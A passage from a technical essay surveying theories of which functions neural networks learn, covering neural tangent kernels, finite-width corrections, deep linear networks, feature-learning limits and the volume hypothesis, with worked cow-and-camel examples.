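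*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) made the statement more precise by comparing a network with its linearised version, which keeps only the starting function and the first-derivative term. If the learning rate is below a threshold that depends on T, the gap between the two outputs at any input stays within a constant multiple of 1/√n throughout training. By this bound, halving the gap could take four times the width.

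### The trained distribution

Write X for the list of training inputs and Y for their labels. T(X, X) is the table of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, and T(x′, X) is the row of values between a new input x′ and each of them. Training the linearised network until it fits the data gives

f∗(x′) = f₀(x′) + T(x′, X) T(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X)),

where f₀ is the function before training. The bracket on the right holds the errors that training has to remove at the training inputs. The factor in front of it converts these corrections into a correction at x′.

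That factor is a list of coefficients, one per training example. Call it c′ for the input x′ and c″ for another input x″. The starting function is a Gaussian process with covariance K, and f∗ is a linear function of it, so f∗ is a Gaussian process too, with

mean c′·Y = T(x′, X) T(X, X)⁻¹ Y

and covariance K(x′, x″) − c′·K(X, x″) − c″·K(X, x′) + c′·K(X, X) c″.

K(x′, x″) is the covariance between the outputs at x′ and x″ at initialisation. When training removes the random errors at the training inputs, it also changes the outputs at x′ and x″. These changes partly cancel the initial randomness there, which gives the two subtracted terms. The changes are themselves random because they depend on the initial outputs at the training inputs, and this gives the final term.

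For a linear model whose weights have standard deviation s, T(x, x′) is x·x′ and K is s²T. With a single training example, the mean and variance then reduce to those of the one-point formula.

The formula gives what Roberts and Yaida asked for, and it depends on the architecture and initialisation through K and T. A similar formula gives the distribution at any earlier moment of training. Jacot and colleagues show that the error splits into independent patterns across the training set, each of which decays exponentially at its own rate. On 512 handwritten digits from MNIST, the second-fastest pattern decayed about 42 times more slowly than the fastest. A network whose training stops early will therefore have learned some patterns and barely begun to learn others.

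### The cow on sand in a wide network

The one-layer ReLU network has

T(x, x′) = K(x, x′) + (x·x′)(π − θ)/2π,

where K comes from training the outgoing weights and the other term from training the incoming ones. For the two cows, T(x, x) = 10 and T(x, x′) = −0.68. After training on the cow on grass, the prediction for the cow on sand therefore has a mean of −0.07 and a variance of 5.04, and 49% of runs get the sign right. The linear model with the same standard deviation of 1 for its starting weights succeeds in 34% of runs.

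The nonlinear network relies less on the shortcut because only about one neuron in ten is active for both cows, so training on one has little effect on the output for the other. But the 49% success rate mostly reflects the random starting function, which training barely changes for the cow on sand. If we subtract each network's starting function from its output, a technique called centring, every run predicts the distribution's mean of −0.07, which is wrong.

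The mean also depends on the relative learning rates of the two layers, and it changes sign if the incoming weights learn at less than about a sixth of the rate of the outgoing ones. If only the outgoing weights learn, T equals K and the mean is +0.03, so every centred run would classify the cow correctly.

When only the last layer learns, the trained distribution also equals the Bayesian posterior over functions, which is the distribution obtained by drawing random weights and keeping those that fit the data. When all the layers learn, the two distributions differ, and Lee and colleagues point out that the trained distribution is then not the posterior of any probabilistic model. The difference is visible in the example above, where training raised the variance at the cow on sand from 5 to 5.04, because conditioning a Gaussian process on exact data can never raise a variance.

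### How closely do finite networks match?

Jacot and colleagues trained ten networks at each of two widths, 50 and 1,000, on four points of a circle. The spread of the trained functions was close to the predicted one even at width 50. After 200 training steps on another task, however, the kernel had grown noticeably in networks of width 500, though it had hardly changed at width 10,000.

In a larger test of the distribution, Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 neurons, on 128 examples, and measured their outputs for inputs along a line between two training inputs. The mean and variance of the outputs closely followed the formula throughout training. The posterior was similar to this result but noticeably different, so the test could distinguish two related theories.

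Lee and colleagues also trained a wide residual network, a practical design for image recognition, on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network had 1,024 channels per layer (the equivalent of width here), and its outputs and accuracy agreed well with those of its linearised version. Because both started from the same random weights, this agreement shows that training was nearly linear, but not that the infinite-width K and T give the right probabilities. In another experiment, they found that a network's own measured kernel predicted its training better than the infinite-width kernel did. Their explanation is that a finite network's kernel initially differs from the limit by about 1/√n but changes by only about 1/n during training.

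The error grew with the size of the dataset and shrank with width. The theorem assumes a fixed dataset as the width goes to infinity, so a width that is large enough for 128 examples may be far too small for a million.

Lee and colleagues suggested that a surprising number of realistic networks might be operating in this regime. A year later, a largely overlapping team tested the idea more thoroughly. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, compared finite networks on CIFAR-10 with the corresponding infinite ones, and the answer depended on the architecture:

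- For fully connected networks, with three layers of 2,048 neurons, the infinite version was more accurate. Averaging the outputs of several trained networks closed the gap. This fits the theory, since averaging removes the variation between seeds and leaves an estimate of the mean prediction.
- For convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, the result depended on the last step. When the network averaged its signals over all positions in the image (pooling), the finite version was more accurate. Without pooling, the infinite version won under basic training.

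Ordinary training practices also made finite networks behave differently from infinite ones. Large learning rates, which lie outside the theorem's assumptions, raised the accuracy of finite networks by 1 to 5 percentage points in most cases tested. Weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero, added another 1 or 2 points. Combining weight decay with early stopping gave the unpooled convolutional networks a further 10 to 15 points, which made them more accurate than their infinite counterparts.

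Similar accuracy is also rather weak evidence for the theory, because two networks can have the same accuracy and make mistakes on different images. The 100-network experiment is better evidence because it compared outputs rather than accuracy, but it used only 128 examples and very wide layers.

The exact formula can also take a lot of compute. Computing one kernel for a pooled convolutional network on the whole of CIFAR-10 took around 1,200 GPU hours, because every pixel position of every image must be compared with every other. The same compute would probably be enough for hundreds of training runs of a small network. The formula therefore beats a histogram of training runs at equal compute only for questions that would need many more runs than that, such as questions about rare outcomes.

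### What the limit leaves out

The coefficients c′ in the mean prediction depend on the training inputs but not on their labels. The similarity between any two photographs in an infinitely wide network is therefore fixed in advance, and would stay the same if we relabelled the cows and camels by background instead of by species. In a finite network, training can adapt the hidden layers to the labels, which is called feature learning. Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, makes the same criticism of infinite networks under Bayesian inference, whose kernel is also fixed in advance, and notes that they perform considerably worse than the best finite networks.

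Each output of the infinite network also learns as though it belonged to its own network, so nothing learned for one label, such as "cow", helps with another, such as "camel".

Most details of the learning algorithm also have no effect on the learned function. Every gradient step, whether on the full dataset or on a batch, changes the function at x′ by T(x′, X) times some list of numbers, so the total change has the same form. If the trained network fits the data exactly, the list for the total change must be T(X, X)⁻¹(Y − f₀(X)). Roberts and Yaida call this algorithm independence. It covers gradient descent, SGD and Newton's method, provided that they reach the exact fit, but not algorithms that rescale each weight's step separately, such as Adam, because these change the kernel. Roberts and Yaida note that in real networks of more than one layer, the learned function does depend on the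 algorithm.

Because the theory leaves out feature learning, it can greatly overestimate how much data a network needs. Suppose an input has 100 components, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of three of them. There are 161,700 possible triples, and their label functions are uncorrelated with one another. With N training examples, the mean prediction is a weighted sum of N functions, T(x′, x₁) to T(x′, x_N), which don't depend on the labels. Such sums span at most N dimensions, while the label functions span 161,700. Averaged over the triples, the mean prediction can therefore explain at most a fraction N/161,700 of the variation in the label.

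A fully connected network initially treats all components alike, so no triple is easier to learn than any other. It needs at least about 80,000 examples to explain half the variation, although twenty are usually enough to identify the triple by elimination. The lower bound doesn't apply to a network whose hidden layers can learn which components matter, but finding them may still be slow.

The gap between infinite and finite networks seems to be much smaller on natural images. In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, suitable preprocessing brought the infinite pooled network's accuracy to within 1 or 2 percentage points of the finite one's.

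Scaling the weights and learning rates differently with width gives limits in which the network learns features. The alternative is to keep the original limit and add corrections to it.

### Corrections in powers of 1/width

Roberts and Yaida treat the infinite-width distribution as the first term of a series,

p(f∗) = p₀(f∗) + p₁(f∗)/n + p₂(f∗)/n² + …,

and calculate p₁. At this order, the second and third derivatives of the output with respect to the weights enter the calculation, alongside the output itself and the first derivative. Derivatives from the fourth onwards contribute only at order 1/n² or smaller.

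Counting powers of n in the one-layer network again shows where the cut-off comes from. The n contributions to the second-derivative term have random signs and largely cancel, so their sum is of order 1/n instead of 1/√n. Those to the third-derivative term are smaller but don't cancel, so their sum is also of order 1/n. The fourth- and fifth-derivative terms are both of order 1/n².

The corrected distribution is Gaussian apart from small distortions that can be calculated. Before training, the distribution of a sum over n neurons differs from a Gaussian by an amount of order 1/n. Training then adds terms that contain squares and cubes of the initial outputs, also multiplied by 1/n.

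Some of these distortions come from random variation in the kernel, since each finite network starts with a slightly different T. This variation affects even the average prediction, and none of the algorithms they consider can remove this effect. Other distortions come from the change in T during training, which is a weak form of feature learning. The details of the algorithm matter again here, because how T changes depends on the errors throughout training and not only on the final fit.

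Roberts and Yaida solve two cases, an idealised algorithm that reaches the fit in two large steps and ordinary gradient descent with many small ones. Both solutions have the same form and differ only in six sets of coefficients. They conjecture that the same holds for other algorithms under squared loss. For a single training example, one of these coefficients is

(1 − ηT) / (T²(2 − ηT)), with T short for T(x, x).

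It equals 1/(2T²) for tiny steps and falls to zero at ηT = 1, where one step fits the example exactly in the linear approximation. It diverges as ηT approaches 2, where training stops converging. The learning rate therefore affects the learned function at order 1/n, although it cancelled out of the infinite-width answer.

### Why depth matters as well as width

The size of the corrections depends on the depth L divided by the width n. An exact calculation for a random ReLU network shows why. Suppose that it has no bias terms (constants added to a neuron's total), and that its weights have the scale that keeps signals the same size on average. Each hidden layer then multiplies the squared length of the signal by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/n. The factors are independent, so after L hidden layers the average square of their product is

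(1 + 5/n)ᴸ ≈ e^(5L/n).

This number is also the ratio of the output's average fourth power to that of a normal variable with the same variance, so it would be 1 if the output were exactly normal. The first-order theory approximates it as 1 + 5L/n.

| Hidden layers | Width | L/n | Exact ratio | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 1.63 | 1.5 |
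| 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.65 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 132 | 6 |

The second and third rows almost agree, although one network is ten times as deep and ten times as wide as the other. At L/n = 0.1, the correction removes most of the infinite-width error. At L/n = 1, the correction is useless, and adding the next few terms would not help. Roberts and Yaida say that networks in this regime behave chaotically and vary enormously from one draw to the next, so they are also hard to train.

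For a network with L = 10 layers of n = 100 neurons, the remaining error of the first-order theory has been estimated at about (L/n)², or 1%. That figure leaves out the constants, and the constant for ReLU is large. In the table, the first-order estimate for this network is 8% too low.

Roberts and Yaida's rough criterion for where the theory stops working includes the constants. They derive it from how much information different neurons share. For a network with ten outputs, the limit is L/n ≈ 0.12 with the smooth tanh activation but only 0.016 with ReLU, so ten ReLU layers would need at least 625 neurons each. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, raise the limit.

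I would not take the shape of a large language model as evidence that the first correction is enough to describe its training. GPT-3, for example, had 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so L/n was about 0.008. But a small L/n is not sufficient, because the calculation also treats the dataset as fixed. The correction terms contain the inverse of T(X, X) more times than the leading term does. As a dataset grows, it usually gains many nearly redundant examples, which make some entries of the inverse very large.

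### Recent tests and fine-tuning

Roberts and Yaida say that they checked their formulas numerically but chose not to print the comparisons. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (2025) now provides some published evidence. It uses diagrams from particle physics to organise the calculation, and gives rules for the corrections at every order in 1/n. The first corrections to K and T brought the theory closer to averages over randomly drawn networks with GeLU neurons, a smooth relative of ReLU. For ReLU, the average of T(x, x) needs no correction at all.

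These comparisons cover only fully connected networks at the start of training, not transformers, the architecture behind most language models. They support the ingredients of the theory but don't test its prediction for the distribution after training.

Researchers have also applied the linear approximation to fine-tuning language models, which means training an existing model further on a narrower task. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) lists several uses of linearised fine-tuning, including adapting language models and combining changes learned on separate tasks. The approximation is more plausible for fine-tuning than for training from scratch, because a pretrained model may already have most of the features it needs and its weights may not have to move far.

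*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) formalises this intuition. It gives an upper bound on the distance between a fine-tuned model and its linearised version, and uses properties of the kernel to predict how well different fine-tuning choices will perform. It also describes earlier work that bounded the difference between the kernels of full fine-tuning and LoRA, which uses fewer resources by training only a small addition to each weight matrix.

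If the bound is tight enough, a developer could predict the result of a fine-tuning run without carrying it out. This would be useful for safety because developers shape much of a model's behaviour after pretraining. But the prediction requires measuring the kernel of one particular pretrained model. The starting function f₀, which was random and supplied all the variation in the infinite-width formula, is now a single known function. Linearised fine-tuning can therefore predict what this model would learn next, but not how likely pretraining was to produce a model with these features.

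## What remains solvable when the network learns its own features?

The infinite-width formula works because the neural tangent kernel T stays fixed during training. When a network learns features, T changes, and the change depends on the data. Under gradient flow with squared loss, the output of any network at an input x′ obeys

df(x′)/dt = −Σᵢ Tₜ(x′, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ),

where Tₜ is the kernel at time t and the sum runs over the training examples. With a constant T, only the sum of the errors over time matters. If T moves, each error counts with the kernel of its own moment. That kernel depends on the current weights, which depend on all the earlier errors, so the path of training can affect the final function.

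Some networks that learn their own features remain solvable, but each known solution restricts the network, the data or the starting weights, or does not predict the whole function.

### One hidden neuron

The smallest example has one hidden neuron and no activation function:

f(x) = a(b·x),

where b holds the incoming weights and a is the outgoing weight. Like the linear model, this network can compute only linear functions. But its kernel is a²(x·x′) + (b·x)(b·x′), which changes whenever a and b do.

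Suppose all the weights start as independent draws from N(0, s²), and gradient flow fits a single example (x, y). The gradient moves b only along x, so the part of b perpendicular to x, written b⊥, keeps its random starting value. Write b∥ for the component along x. Since a grows at a rate proportional to b∥, and b∥ grows at the same rate times a, the difference c = a² − b∥² never changes. At the end of training a·b∥·|x| must equal y, and these two conditions determine the final outgoing weight a∗:

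a∗² = ½( c + √(c² + 4y²/|x|²) ).

The trained network then predicts

f∗(x′) = y(x·x′)/|x|² + a∗(b⊥·x′).

The first term is the linear model's mean prediction. The second is the random part, and it now contains a∗, which depends on the label. For tiny starting weights, c is negligible and a∗² is close to |y|/|x|.

When the network is trained on the cow on grass, x = (3, 1) with label 1, its mean prediction for the cow on sand, x′ = (−3, 1), is −0.8, as before. At s = 0.1 the standard deviation is 0.11, compared with 0.19 in the linear model. If the label were 2, the standard deviation would rise to 0.15, because the network has to increase a to fit a larger label, and a larger a also amplifies its response in directions the data don't constrain. In the linear model it would stay at 0.19, because labels cannot affect the standard deviation when the kernel is fixed.

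This is a complete distribution of learned functions, derived from all five inputs, for a network whose kernel changes during training, but the network has only one neuron and the dataset only one example.

### Deep linear networks learn one mode at a time

A deep linear network has several layers of weights but no activation functions. With two layers, f(x) = W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) derives exactly how the weights of such networks change during training, for a special class of starting weights.

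The solution splits the dataset into modes, which come from the singular value decomposition of the table of input-output correlations. Each mode pairs one pattern of inputs with one pattern of outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the two go together in the data. The solution assumes that the inputs are whitened, meaning their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It also assumes that the starting weights line up with the modes, so that each mode has its own route through the hidden layer and does not interfere with the others.

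Each mode then behaves like a network with two weights, a into the hidden layer and b out of it. If a and b start out equal, their product u, the strength that the network has learned so far, obeys du/dt = 2u(s − u). The solution is

u(t) = s e^(2st) / ( e^(2st) − 1 + s/u₀ ),

where u₀ is the starting value and the learning rate sets the unit of time. The curve is S-shaped because the kernel of the two-weight network is a² + b² = 2u. Learning is slow while u is small, speeds up as the kernel grows, and slows down again as the error vanishes. A mode reaches half its strength at time ln(s/u₀ − 1)/2s, so strong modes come first.

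The table compares two modes of strengths 3 and 1, with u₀ = 0.001, to the same modes in a single-layer linear model initialised at zero.

| Time | Two layers, strength 3 | Two layers, strength 1 | One layer, strength 3 | One layer, strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 1.90 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 2.59 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 2.85 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 2.95 | 0.98 |
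| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 | 2.98 | 0.99 |

If training stops at time 2, the two-layer network has learned 98% of the strong mode and 5% of the weak one. Suppose the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) represent a cow and a camel, and the network's two outputs represent having four legs and having a hump. The strong mode is what the animals share and the weak mode is how they differ, so the target outputs are (2.12, −0.71) for the cow and (2.12, 0.71) for the camel. The stopped network outputs (2.08, −0.04) and (2.08, 0.04), so it has learned that both animals have four legs but almost nothing about the hump. The one-layer model never passes through such a stage, because at any time it has learned the same fraction of both modes.

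The formula also gives the distribution of outcomes over random starts. Inverting it shows that the weak mode is more than half learned at time 2 if and only if u₀ exceeds 0.018. If the common starting value of a and b is drawn from N(0, 0.05²), that happens in about 0.7% of runs.

Every run that converges learns the same function, so there is no distribution to predict at the end of training. This is because whitened inputs cover every input direction, which leaves only one linear function that fits the data. The exception is a network whose hidden layer has fewer neurons than the data have modes, because it can learn only the strongest modes. With a single hidden neuron, the network in the example would never learn to tell the cow from the camel.

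Ordinary random weights don't line up with the modes. In simulations that started from small random weights, Saxe and colleagues found that the formula was still a good approximation, though competition between modes delayed learning somewhat. A nonlinear network with tanh neurons also followed similar curves on the same task, but they warn that this probably depends on the problem.

More layers make the outcome of a stopped run more sensitive to the starting weights. In the two-layer example, halving u₀ delays the weak mode by about 10%. In the limit of many layers, the waiting time is proportional to 1/u₀, so halving u₀ doubles it.

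### Exact solutions from other starting weights

The assumption that a and b start out equal hides a choice between lazy and rich training. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, removed it. For two weights, let λ = b² − a², which stays constant during training. The learned strength then obeys

du/dt = √(λ² + 4u²) (s − u).

The square root is the kernel. If λ is zero, this is the equation for the S-shaped curve. If λ is much larger than s, the kernel barely changes, and every mode approaches its target exponentially at the same rate, as in the one-layer model. A network of any width can therefore be lazy if one layer starts with much larger weights than the other, and stopping early then no longer separates the cow-and-camel modes.

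The solution of Dominé and colleagues covers full weight matrices, including initial weights that are not aligned with the modes, and gives the function and the kernel at every moment of training. It requires whitened inputs, a hidden layer as large as the smaller of the input and output layers, and initial weights for which W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ is λ times the identity matrix. They show that a standard random initialisation approaches this last condition in the infinite-width limit, but a finite random network generally satisfies it only approximately. Where these requirements hold, one could sample many initialisations and apply the formula to each to estimate the distribution of functions at any stopping time, without training any networks.

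*Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) describes training from ordinary random weights instead of special starting weights, and includes the effects of width, depth, dataset size and the strength of feature learning. It also assumes random data, so it cannot be used to predict which function a network will learn from a particular dataset.

Dominé and colleagues also trained networks with different values of λ to associate living things with their properties. All of the networks learned the same function on this task. The researchers then added a new property and trained the networks to associate it with one item, keeping the rest of the weights frozen. Networks with zero or positive λ extended the new property to related items, but those with negative λ did not. So even a perfect prediction of the learned function would not be enough for a developer to predict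 how the network will respond to further training.

In nonlinear networks, larger weights in the outgoing layer can speed up feature learning instead of preventing it, so the lesson about λ does not carry over directly.

### An exact posterior for any dataset

With whitened inputs, training can end at only one linear function, but when there are fewer examples than input components, many linear functions fit the data. *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2022) solves this second case for any such dataset and for networks of any depth and widths with one output. It replaces training with Bayesian inference, so its result is the posterior over functions.

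The network computes f(x) = θ·x for some combined weight vector θ, so the distribution of θ determines the distribution of learned functions. The training data fix the component of θ in the span of the training inputs. This component is θ∗, the smallest vector that fits the data, and the mean prediction is θ∗·x. The rest of θ is equally likely to point in any direction perpendicular to the training inputs, so only the distribution of its length remains to be found. Hanin and Zlokapa give this distribution exactly, in terms of special functions called Meijer G-functions.

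The data affect the length of the unseen part only when the network has at least one hidden layer, because all components of θ are then products that share the same weights. A dataset that requires a long θ∗ is evidence that the shared weights are large, and large shared weights make the unseen part longer too. The one-neuron network showed the same effect under gradient flow.

For wide networks, the exact result simplifies. Let P be the number of examples, d the number of input components, and D the number of hidden layers times P divided by the width, which Hanin and Zlokapa call the effective depth. When the weights have the scale that keeps signals the same size on average, a new input that is perpendicular to the training data and has length 1 gets a normally distributed prediction with mean zero and

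variance |θ∗|² / ( P(1 + t) ), where t solves (1 + t)e^(Dt) = |θ∗|²d/P.

Suppose there are 1,000 input components and 100 examples, and |θ∗|² is 4. With no hidden layers, the standard deviation is 0.03 whatever the labels are. With ten hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, D is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.1. The standard deviation approaches 0.2 as D grows without bound. In that limit t is zero, and an unseen direction gets the same average squared weight, |θ∗|²/P, as the directions that the data determine. D depends on the product of depth and dataset size, so doubling the number of layers has the same effect on D as doubling the dataset.

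This is the most complete result for networks with several layers. It gives the whole distribution over functions for a particular dataset, architecture and initialisation. However, it conditions on a perfect fit instead of modelling gradient descent, and it covers only linear functions.

### Wide networks that learn features

Nonlinear networks can also learn features in an infinite-width limit, if one scales the output differently. In the limit with a fixed kernel, a factor of 1/√n multiplies the sum over n neurons. The alternative is

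f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ φ(wᵢ·x),

with a learning rate that grows with n to compensate. To change the output by 1, the neurons must now change their contributions vᵢφ(wᵢ·x) by about 1 on average, so each neuron's weights have to move by an amount that does not shrink with width. Researchers call this the mean-field limit. The version for networks of any depth is the maximal-update parameterisation, which engineers also use to choose learning rates for large models by tuning small ones.

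Under the new scaling, all runs that use the same batches learn the same function in the infinite-width limit. The network's initial output is an average of n independent random terms with mean zero, so its size is about 1/√n and it vanishes as n grows. This removes the only source of variation between seeds in the fixed-kernel solution. The kernel still changes during training, but it is an average over infinitely many neurons, so it changes in the same way in all of these runs.

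In the infinite-width limit, the distribution is a single function, so predicting it means finding that function. At finite width n, the kernels vary between runs by about 1/√n of their size, or 1% for 10,000 neurons. This may describe very wide networks well, but it leaves out large differences between seeds. For example, an infinite network starts with no bias towards either the red or the green colour channel, so it cannot reproduce an arbitrary split between runs like the one among Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents.

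### Solving for the moving kernel

Finding the single function requires knowing the kernel throughout training. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) derived equations for how the kernel evolves in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, using dynamical mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics.

The equations track two tables for each layer. The feature table records how similar the layer's signals are for every pair of training inputs at every pair of times. The gradient table records the same for the derivatives of the output with respect to those signals. Multiplying matching entries of the two kinds of table and summing over layers gives the neural tangent kernel.

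In the limit, the neurons in a layer are independent draws from one distribution of possible histories. The tables determine this distribution, because they set the statistics of the signals that each neuron receives. The distribution in turn determines the tables, which are averages over it. The equations express the condition that the two agree. For deep linear networks they reduce to matrix algebra. Otherwise one solves them numerically:

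1. Guess the tables.
2. Use them to simulate the training histories of many independent neurons.
3. Average over these neurons to get new tables.
4. Repeat until the tables stop changing.

A parameter γ₀ sets the strength of feature learning, and γ₀ = 0 gives back the fixed kernel. For a linear network with one hidden layer, one output and whitened inputs, the fitted strength u obeys

du/dt = 2√(1 + γ₀²u²) (s − u),

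where s is the length of the list of labels. Apart from a change in the unit of time, this is the equation for two weights with λ = 2/γ₀. An infinitely wide linear network with random starting weights thus follows the same curve as a network with two weights.

Bordelon and Pehlevan tested the nonlinear equations on a network with three hidden layers of 2,500 tanh neurons, trained on ten CIFAR-10 images. The predictions matched the loss curve, the distribution of the neurons' signals before and after training, and the tables themselves. Agreement was nearly perfect once layers had about 500 neurons. The full equations also tracked the training of a linear network with five hidden layers and strong feature learning, where simpler approximations, including a fixed kernel and its first correction, failed.

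The test used only ten images because solving the equations takes so much computation. Training a network of width N on P examples for T steps takes time proportional to PN²T, whereas solving the equations takes time proportional to P³T³. The ratio of the second to the first is (PT/N)², so, leaving constants aside, solving the equations is faster than a single training run only if the width is greater than the number of examples times the number of steps. This holds for ten images, 100 steps and a width of 2,500. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, 1,000 steps and a width of 1,000, solving the equations would take as long as 2.5 billion training runs, and each table would hold 2.5 million billion numbers.

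That comparison is worse for the theory than it looks, because the infinite-width limit doesn't vary between seeds, so one training run of a very wide network gives nearly the same answer. Bordelon and Pehlevan also show how to calculate the variation at finite width, to leading order, as normally distributed fluctuations around the limit. Doing this in full means inverting a matrix with a row for every entry of every table, which would take far more computation still.

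A simpler formula survives in one important case. If the training includes weight decay and the activation function is ReLU or linear, the final function of the infinite network is

f∗(x′) = T(x′, X)( T(X, X) + rI )⁻¹ Y,

where T is now the kernel at the end of training and r is a constant that grows with the weight decay and the depth. The fixed-kernel mean has the same form with r = 0. But this T depends on the labels and the course of training, so one must still find it before the formula is of any use.

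Given a particular dataset, architecture and training procedure, the equations give the function that a very wide network will learn. Bordelon and Pehlevan acknowledge that their derivation is not fully rigorous, although at γ₀ = 1 it agrees with a result Yang and Hu obtained by another method. They also assume that the numbers of training examples and steps stay fixed as the width grows, whereas large modern networks have many more training examples than neurons in a layer.

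### Nonlinear networks with Gaussian inputs

Assumptions about the inputs can also simplify the problem. If each input has independent standard normal components, the totals wᵢ·x that enter the neurons are jointly normal, and their distribution depends only on the dot products between the weight vectors. Averages over the data, such as the test error, therefore depend on a few dot products instead of all the weights.

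Physicists often study feature learning in a teacher-student model, where a fixed teacher network produces the labels and a student network learns from them. If each network has two hidden neurons and only the student's incoming weights change, seven dot products describe the training, however many components the input has. Three are among the student's weight vectors and four are between the student's and the teacher's. When the input has many components and each step uses a fresh example, these seven numbers follow deterministic equations that a computer can solve quickly.

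Simon and colleagues survey many related models. In single-index and multi-index models, the label depends on the input only through one direction or a few. Networks can provably learn such labels from fewer examples than any fixed-kernel method needs, because they find the relevant directions. Other work gives exact results for networks whose activation function is the square. Simon and colleagues conclude that each model describes part of nonlinear learning and that no unified framework has emerged.

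These models include nonlinear feature learning, which deep linear networks lack. However, they replace the dataset with a simple probability distribution, such as a Gaussian, and the results describe a typical dataset drawn from it. Photographs of cows do not follow a Gaussian distribution, and we often want to know about the accidental details of a particular dataset, such as a shortage of photographs of cows on sand.

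### Predicting scales instead of functions

The exact solutions usually no longer apply after a small change to the set-up. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, call the underlying problem a "curse of details". Every choice of architecture, activation function, data and training procedure affects the outcome. They think it unlikely that any theory will account for all of these choices accurately, so they propose to predict only how quantities scale.

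Their example is the integral of g(x/P) over all x. Its exact value depends on g, and for most choices of g there is no formula for it, but doubling P always doubles the integral.

Rubin and colleagues estimate how many training examples a network needs to learn a given target function. Like Hanin and Zlokapa, they use a Bayesian posterior, but theirs allows some error on the training data. Very few random networks resemble the target, and each training example can raise the probability of those networks by only a limited factor. If one random network in e¹⁰⁰ resembles the target, the number of examples needed is therefore at least a constant times 100.

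That probability is hard to calculate, so Rubin and colleagues estimate it for several patterns of feature learning and pick the most probable. In one pattern, no neuron learns anything specific, while in others some neurons specialise, meaning they come to respond to one feature of the target. The table gives their results for a network with two hidden layers, of widths N₁ and N₂, that learns a cubic function of one direction in a d-dimensional Gaussian input. The last two columns apply the formulas to d = 20 and N₂ = 500.

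| Pattern | Examples needed, up to a constant | N₁ = 50 | N₁ = 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feature learning | d³ | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Neurons specialise in the second hidden layer | √(N₂d) | 100 | 100 |
| Neurons specialise in the first hidden layer | (N₁N₂d)^(1/3) | 79 | 200 |

The pattern with the smallest number should appear. Feature learning thus greatly reduces the number of examples needed, and widening the first hidden layer should move the specialised neurons from that layer to the next. In Rubin and colleagues' experiments, the number of specialised neurons in the first layer initially grew with N₁, as predicted, before specialisation shifted to the second layer. Their experiments also matched their prediction of how the number of examples needed by an attention layer, the main component of a transformer, grows with the length of the text.

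These predictions about nonlinear networks take only a few lines of algebra, but they leave the constants unknown, so the method cannot determine whether a given network needs 1,000 examples or 3,000. The rules for how features pass from layer to layer are unproven heuristics. The method also assumes that training has run long enough with random noise to reach the posterior, and its bound gives no information when the network must fit the data exactly. It gives a threshold for whether the network learns the target and identifies which layer learns the features, but it does not predict the rest of the distribution of learned functions.

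The curse of details is a good reason to doubt that anyone will derive an accurate formula by hand for each new architecture. It is a weaker objection to an algorithm that takes the details as inputs, as the equations of Bordelon and Pehlevan do. The problem with such an algorithm is how much computation it needs, which better numerical methods might reduce.

Scaling arguments could be useful for toy problems in which a network may learn a shortcut instead of the core feature. If it takes 100 examples to learn the shortcut and 8,000 to learn the core feature, a developer with 1,000 examples should expect the network to learn the shortcut, even if both estimates are off by a factor of two. But Rubin and colleagues have so far analysed targets with a single feature to learn, and these toy problems have at least two. They list interactions between several features as an open problem.

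## Can the training path be ignored and weight settings counted instead?

Following a network that learns its own features through training takes either a great deal of computation or a drastically simplified problem. A bolder proposal leaves the training path out altogether. It holds that training finds each function roughly in proportion to the share of random weight settings that compute it, among all the settings that fit the data:

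P(training finds f) ≈ V(f) / (the sum of V(g) over all functions g that fit the data).

Here V(f) is the probability that a network with random weights computes f. The right-hand side is the Bayesian posterior over functions. The simplest way to sample from it, called guess and check, is to draw random weights until a draw fits the training data. Researchers call the proposal the volume hypothesis, though some use the name for the narrower claim that most weight settings that fit the data, measured by volume, also generalise well.

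If the hypothesis were accurate, it would settle how to count in the argument about scheming, whose defenders want to count weight settings instead of functions. It can't be exactly true, because its right-hand side leaves out the learning algorithm, which can affect the result. For the cow on sand, gradient descent succeeded in 20% of runs and sign-based descent in 32% from the same starting distribution, and one posterior can't match both. But the hypothesis could still be a good approximation for larger networks.

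### One neuron with two inputs

For a single neuron, we can calculate exactly what share of weight settings produces each function. Suppose the neuron answers "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive, where x₁ and x₂ are each +1 or −1, and w₁, w₂ and b are independent draws from N(0, 1). There are four possible input pairs and therefore 16 possible yes-or-no functions.

If |b| is larger than |w₁| + |w₂|, the inputs can't change the answer, so the neuron always outputs yes or always outputs no. Each of these two functions comes from 10.8% of the random draws, and by symmetry so does each of the four functions that depend on only one input. Another eight functions give one of the four input combinations a different answer from the other three, and each comes from 4.4% of the draws. The last two functions output yes only when the inputs are equal or only when they differ, and no setting of the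 weights can produce them.

Now train the neuron on two examples, (1, 1) and (1, −1), both labelled "yes". Four functions fit:

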